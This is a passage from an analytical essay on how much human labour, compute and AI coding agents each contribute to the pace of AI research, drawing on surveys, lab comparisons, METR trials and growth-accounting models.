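| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5× to 10× |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3× to 10× |

Even the most optimistic answer is far smaller than 900. Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of work waiting for compute. They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because coding time limits many small experiments. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2.

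Estimates of how much labour could reduce the need for compute varied widely. The estimated gain from eliminating all bugs, counting badly chosen questions as bugs, ranged from 5 percent to a factor of five. The estimated gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to a factor of ten.

With equal weights, progress 2 to 20 times as fast corresponds to a $\rho$ between about −1 and −0.07. But Cobb-Douglas fits the same answers if labour's weight is between 0.10 and 0.44, since $900^{0.10}$ is about 2 and $900^{0.44}$ is about 20. The interviews therefore suggest that adding labour alone can't speed up progress very much, but they don't show whether this is because researchers need chips or because labour has a small weight.

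The sample is also small and unrepresentative. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewees' hopes may also have influenced their answers. One was glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because the alternative "just sounds terrifying."

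### Surveys of the wider field

Most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs, and in 2022 they were more worried about people than about chips. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States that year and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

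Ninety percent of respondents said that specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while only 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also dropped projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

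The same people gave a different answer about the field as a whole. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, compared with 32 percent for more researchers and 31 percent for better algorithms. The two answers are consistent, because skilled people can be essential to every project without explaining how fast the field advances.

Respondents who used more compute were more worried about getting enough of it and more likely to spend extra money on it. The average answer is therefore weak evidence about the frontier labs, which use far more than anyone else. Researchers may also have said that talent matters most partly because it flatters them.

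The survey's predictions look more dated. Respondents expected compute to matter less in the coming decade. The share who strongly agreed that it would drive progress fell to 40 percent, while the share for algorithms rose to 53 percent. They answered a few months before ChatGPT came out. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI* then cited the survey alongside the claim that growth in the largest models' compute needs was slowing. Micah Musser, the survey report's lead author, warned in The Hill against designing policies for "a few important but anomalous language models." Those models soon became central to the field, and their training compute kept growing fast. The high-compute minority in the survey was the more relevant group for explaining frontier progress.

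AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, asked them more directly how much progress would have been lost with fewer people or more expensive hardware. The table gives the median answers from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Less progress (2016) | Less progress (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
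| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% |

Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all authors at two major machine learning conferences, and each received a random selection of its questions.

The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because the number of researchers changes by a factor of two and the final cost of hardware by a factor of four. Losing a quarter of progress when researchers are halved implies an elasticity of about 0.42, since $2^{-0.42}$ is 0.75. By the same method, the hardware answer for 2022 implies 0.66, which would give researchers 39 percent of the combined weight. But hardware would be four times as expensive only at the end of the period. Using the average gap,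 which is about twofold, lowers researchers' weight to 24 percent. The 0.3 suggested by the Chinese companies' accounts falls within that range, though the two weights don't measure quite the same thing, because cheap hardware also allows larger training runs. The same two calculations for the 2016 answers give researchers 51 or 34 percent.

Researchers thus gave hardware more credit in 2022 than in 2016, perhaps partly because of the news. The ranking held in a 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that cheaper computing had the largest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithmic progress had the smallest. However, surprisingly many people answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misread the questions. The 2016 wording may also have widened the gap between the two answers, because its example answers were 50 percent for researchers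 and 75 percent for hardware.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), experts also considered the opposite case, in which compute is unlimited and people are scarce, and 51.2 percent of participants said this would at least double the rate of progress. If the typical expert meant roughly a doubling, people and compute would be strong complements, with a $\rho$ of about −1 at equal weights. But because the answer was "at least" double, the typical expert may have expected a much larger increase.

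### Labs with few chips

Labs that have people but lack compute provide better evidence than opinions do, and Chinese labs come closest to a test. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls made compute harder to get without directly reducing the number of Chinese researchers. Because compute and researcher numbers usually grow together, an analyst needs this kind of break to separate their effects.

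Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The gap in capability is modest by comparison. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

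How far a lab with a tenth of the compute should lag depends on how fast efficiency improves. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the expected lag is about 11 months. A lag of seven months would then mean that Chinese labs had made up a good part of the gap by other means. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the expected lag is only seven and a half months, and Chinese labs would have made up almost none of the gap. The tenfold compute deficit is also based on total spending at a few companies, and the gap in training compute may be smaller.

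DeepSeek is the best-known case. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, its reasoning model R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek is reputed to have a small, young team. If so, it is a bad example of headcount replacing compute, since it had little of either, and would fit better with the idea that skill can save compute. But DeepSeek doesn't appear to pay unusually high salaries. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year there and $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, or about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living.

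Ho doubts that labs with less compute invent faster than labs with more. Having less may push them to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several respected methods. But Google and OpenAI developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Those labs can both test ideas at scale and outbid others for researchers, so we can't tell from their record which advantage mattered more.

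Some compute-rich labs also did less with their chips. Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both inefficient for their size, which fits with GPT-5 matching Grok 4 on far less training compute. But OpenAI's better methods didn't come from people alone, since the company had also spent heavily on experiments.

### Copying and distillation

A lab that follows others can skip much of the research that the leader had to do. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models work, several labs built their own within months, some with far less training compute. They didn't have to repeat the experiments, including the failed ones, that led OpenAI to the idea. Counting only a follower's own staff and chips therefore overstates how well its researchers can make up for a lack of compute.

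Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has a similar effect. From patchy evidence, Ho guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By comparison, distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens.

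In July 2026, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). It wasn't clear what had closed the gap. Moonshot's researchers may have found ways to do more with fewer chips, or they may have benefited indirectly from the leaders' compute. Scores on well-known tests may also overstate the abilities of models trained on other models' answers.

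SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, other labs work out what it did and catch up, and the gap opens again with the next advance. This pattern fits copying better than independent invention. If researchers could fully make up for a lack of compute, labs with fewer chips should sometimes make the advance first.

Copying also has limits. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so a lab that knows roughly what a rival did still has to test it. Large labs can also copy smaller ones. Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably can't make up for the gap at the frontier, though a breakthrough could change that.

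Universities, the extreme case of many researchers with little compute, write most AI papers but build almost no notable models. They can still achieve much of what a better-equipped lab has done once the approach is known. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's estimate used about half the training compute. The team knew only the broad outlines of AlphaFold 2's design, but DeepMind had begun without knowing even those, or whether the problem could be solved.

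### Experiments that could settle more of it

Every comparison between labs mixes the effects of people, chips and borrowed ideas, so Ho and Whitfill want researchers to vary the inputs deliberately. Even good counts of a lab's staff and compute leave out borrowed ideas. For example, the Transformer's residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers of the network, owe much to work on computer vision.

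Their idea of assigning compute budgets at random would reveal $\sigma$ if team size varied too. Suppose an experimenter gives ten times the compute to a normal team and to a team ten times as large. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, both teams' output rises 3.2-fold. If people and compute are complements with a $\rho$ of −0.4, the normal team's output rises 2.4-fold and the large team's 4.1-fold, because the large team had more ideas it lacked the compute to test. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of $\sigma$, the normal team gains more, with a 4.6-fold rise compared with 2.2-fold for the large team.

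A second proposal is to test how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. If most work well at large scale, a lab can replace large experiments with small ones and careful thought. Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much progress comes from data rather than algorithms. Patel and Han have since run a small-scale experiment on this question.

These experiments would have to run for months to capture more than quick fixes, and a team that knows it is in a trial may choose safer ideas than usual. The hardest problem is scale, because testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Only a few companies have that much, and they have little reason to publish results that would help rivals decide how to split a budget between people and chips.

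## Counting AI agents as part of the research workforce

Until 2025, an analyst could measure the labour in AI research by counting people, because AI tools mostly suggested snippets of code and a person did the rest. Coding agents now write, run and correct code with little supervision, and a headcount doesn't include that work. In OpenAI's research organisation, the total running time of agents was shorter than the staff's working time until June 2026. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

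### Tools or extra workers

One way to include agents is to treat them as tools that raise each researcher's output. Labour is then $L \times u$, where $L$ is quality-adjusted human labour and $u$ is the factor by which AI raises a person's output. But $u$ depends on what the same people would have produced without AI, which nobody observes.

An analyst can instead count agents as extra workers. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as

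$$N = K\,C^{\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the compute that runs the agents and $C$ is their capability. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies $C$ by about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues derive a $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.3 from research that they consider out of date. With those values, each extra point makes the same compute worth 16 to 35 percent more labour, so a lab's AI workforce can grow overnight when a better model arrives.

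This method requires an estimate of how much an agent's workday is worth relative to a person's. If the two were worth the same, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would make its research labour 4.1 times what its staff alone provided. If an agent's workday were worth a tenth as much, the factor would be 1.3. Using both methods at once would count the same work twice.

Spending on agents is easier to observe than their usefulness. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A junior researcher who earns $350,000 a year costs about $1,400 per working day. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median of almost nothing in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' usage had recently been doubling about monthly. *AI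 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

Such growth can't last long. If the median researcher's usage kept doubling every month from $600 a day, it would reach about $2.5 million a day after a year. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

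The share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Suppose it ended at 5 percent. If budget shares approximate elasticities, the added agents raised research effort by only about 5 percent, because they had little weight while their share of the budget was small.

But that method could badly underestimate agents' contribution. A budget share reflects the value of a little more agent time. If agents do useful work far more cheaply than people, the total value of having them is much greater than their cost. Estimates of $u$ are meant to include that whole gain.

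### Trials, surveys and staff estimates

Randomized trials provide the most reliable estimates of $u$, but the published ones predate the agents of 2026. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A second trial, begun in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The estimated time savings from AI were 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and 4 percent for the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero.

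METR considers the second trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones that AI helps most, so the real gain was probably larger than the trial's estimate.

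Surveys cover newer tools but rely on people's own judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, and asked how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, 1.4 to 2 times for value.

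Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

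The highest estimate comes from a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the true gain somewhat lower. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

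| Evidence | Period | Output with AI relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84× |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.2× (0.9× to 1.6×) |
| METR's second trial, new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04× (0.9× to 1.2×) |
| METR's survey, value of work | Early 2026 | 1.4× to 2× |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3× |
| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | 4× |
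| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8× (relative to 2024) |

The table exaggerates the upward trend over time because the numbers also rise as the method gets weaker. METR's survey provides a fairer comparison because the same people answered the same question for several dates. They put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they may not have remembered the previous year accurately.

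OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, which gives them a reason to publish impressive figures. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Builds AI* that public information on AI's use in AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Outside evidence from OpenAI's code

To avoid relying on self-reports, Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, then added up these hours for each working day of 41 core contributors.

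In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of those days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could have done by hand. The share was 2 percent a year earlier, though that figure is based on only 101 working days. It was about 1 percent in the second half of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026.

The hours are rough estimates, and for the median change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. They are also an upper limit on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs. About 75% of days in the latest quarter still contained less than 12 hours of estimated work, so the typical day was much less dramatic. Codex is also a software product, so faster work on it doesn't necessarily mean faster research on new models.

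### Why faster coding speeds up research less

Research consists of many tasks, and the slow ones hold back the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how this limits AI's effect on research. The effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical bottleneck is about as strong as in Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a job gets done when only part of the work can be shared.

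Suppose a small research project takes eight hours, four for coding and four for choosing the idea, waiting for results and interpreting them. AI makes the coding four times as fast, so it now takes one hour and the project takes five. The speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/4} = \frac{8}{5} = 1.6.$$

Even if coding took no time, the project would still take four hours, so it could never go more than twice as fast.

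The example keeps people's effort on each task fixed. In Jones's full model, a lab can move people and money from the work that AI has sped up to the work that remains. The same fourfold gain then makes research 1.78 times as fast, and the limit rises from 2 to 4. Labs can therefore ease a bottleneck by reorganising, although reassigning staff doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

Anthropic's code figures suggest that its researchers have reorganised their work. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and half the work was coding, code output could at most double. It rose eightfold, so the typical project must now involve far more code. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses the eightfold rise to estimate the gain in researchers' total output. With a Cobb-Douglas function and half of the time spent on coding, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8 times the output. The estimate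 hardly changes with stronger bottlenecks. At the strength that Jones considers typical, producing eight times the code would require coding to be 23 times as fast and take up only 17 percent of researchers' time, and their output would be 2.75 times as high.

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for that would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or fun, even when it adds little to the research. But the calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with other tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

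Compute for experiments is another bottleneck. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's newer weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under these weights, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. That could explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was still "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain.

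The table shows what the example of the eight-hour project would mean for overall AI progress if algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, from an original efficiency gain of 3.5-fold a year, and training compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Coding | 4× |
| A researcher's total output | 1.6× |
| Research effort, with experiment compute unchanged | 1.3× |
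| Growth of effective compute | 1.14× |

A fourfold gain in coding makes AI progress about 14 percent faster at first. The effect fades as ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps improving.

Agents are still much better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen, citing OpenAI's November figures, reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says high-level planning accounts for very little of what its researchers ask agents to do. In the first half of 2026, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents eventually completed.

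Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and had its models suggest a next step. Another AI model, which was shown how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. AI can evidently help researchers avoid some mistakes, but it doesn't yet match their good decisions.

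Bottlenecks can also appear in new places. Anthropic found that its staff couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so it introduced an automated reviewer. At OpenAI, agents have relieved an old bottleneck by helping researchers fix failed experiments, and one support team stopped holding its help sessions. Experiments per person at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main cause.

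### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

AI assistance could matter much more in the future if it feeds on itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models speed up research, and faster research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more people or chips. In their model, this requires

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

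They take $r$, the returns to research effort, to be about 1. For the last term, the gain in capability from better algorithms, they estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The middle term, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point, must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, and when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff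 believe, the gain per point is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

At 9 percent, each improvement still leads to further ones, but they get smaller. A 10 percent improvement in efficiency would eventually lead to further improvements of about 6, 3 and 2 percent, and so on, bringing the total to a little over 20 percent. At 15 percent or more, the later improvements wouldn't shrink.

The true figure is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain also describes people's output, whereas the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. Using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. The twofold gain from METR's survey would make it about 2 percent.

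The gain per point also seems to be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. By the square-root rule, researchers' output grew by a factor of 1.8 in those two quarters, while the best models gained perhaps 7 or 8 points. That is about 8 percent per point, versus 6.5 percent over all 16 points by the same method. The difference is small and could come from wordier code.

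The threshold is uncertain because it depends on $r$. It falls to 10 percent with an $r$ of 1.5 and to 8 percent with an $r$ of 2, which is below the original estimate. If the gain per point is only 5 percent, though, $r$ would have to exceed 3. The 6.5 points are also uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues derived them from the effect of training compute. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, they would add fewer points with a fixed number of chips, and the threshold would be higher.

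### Explaining progress in 2026

Leaving AI labour out of the workforce count for 2020 to 2024 introduces little error. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code before February 2025.

By 2026, leaving AI out of the accounting means attributing its contribution to something else. The table adds AI assistance to Greenblatt's growth accounting, in which quality-adjusted labour doubles every year and has a weight of 0.6, while experiment compute quadruples every year and has a weight of 0.4. The second row uses the increase in METR's survey from 1.3 to 2 times, or 1.5-fold in a year. The third assumes that Kwa's entire 2.5-fold gain came within a year, which is probably too generous.

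| Growth in output per researcher from AI | Share from hiring | Share from AI assistance | Share from experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020 to 2024) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 1.5× a year | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| 2.5× a year | 27% | 36% | 36% |

In these examples, AI assistance accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the growth in research effort. The share from hiring falls even though the labs hire as fast as before. These shares depend heavily on self-reports and code counts, so they are much less certain than those for earlier years.

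Agents are a better candidate than hiring for explaining any recent acceleration, because their contribution grew from almost nothing while headcount was already growing fast. That fits METR's view that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Agents therefore can't easily explain how the acceleration began. The size of the acceleration is also unclear. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the lowest would leave little to explain.

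The split of growth in research effort between people and compute depends on how the analyst counts agents. If agents count as tools that raise the productivity of human labour, people account for 55 to 64 percent of the growth in the table's last two rows. If they count as workers that run on chips, their contribution goes to compute, whose share becomes 66 to 73 percent. Either way, AI assistance does not come from hiring more researchers or training them faster.

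Agents also compete with experiments for chips. A lab that gives its researchers more agents gets more ideas and code to test, but has less compute left to test them. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.
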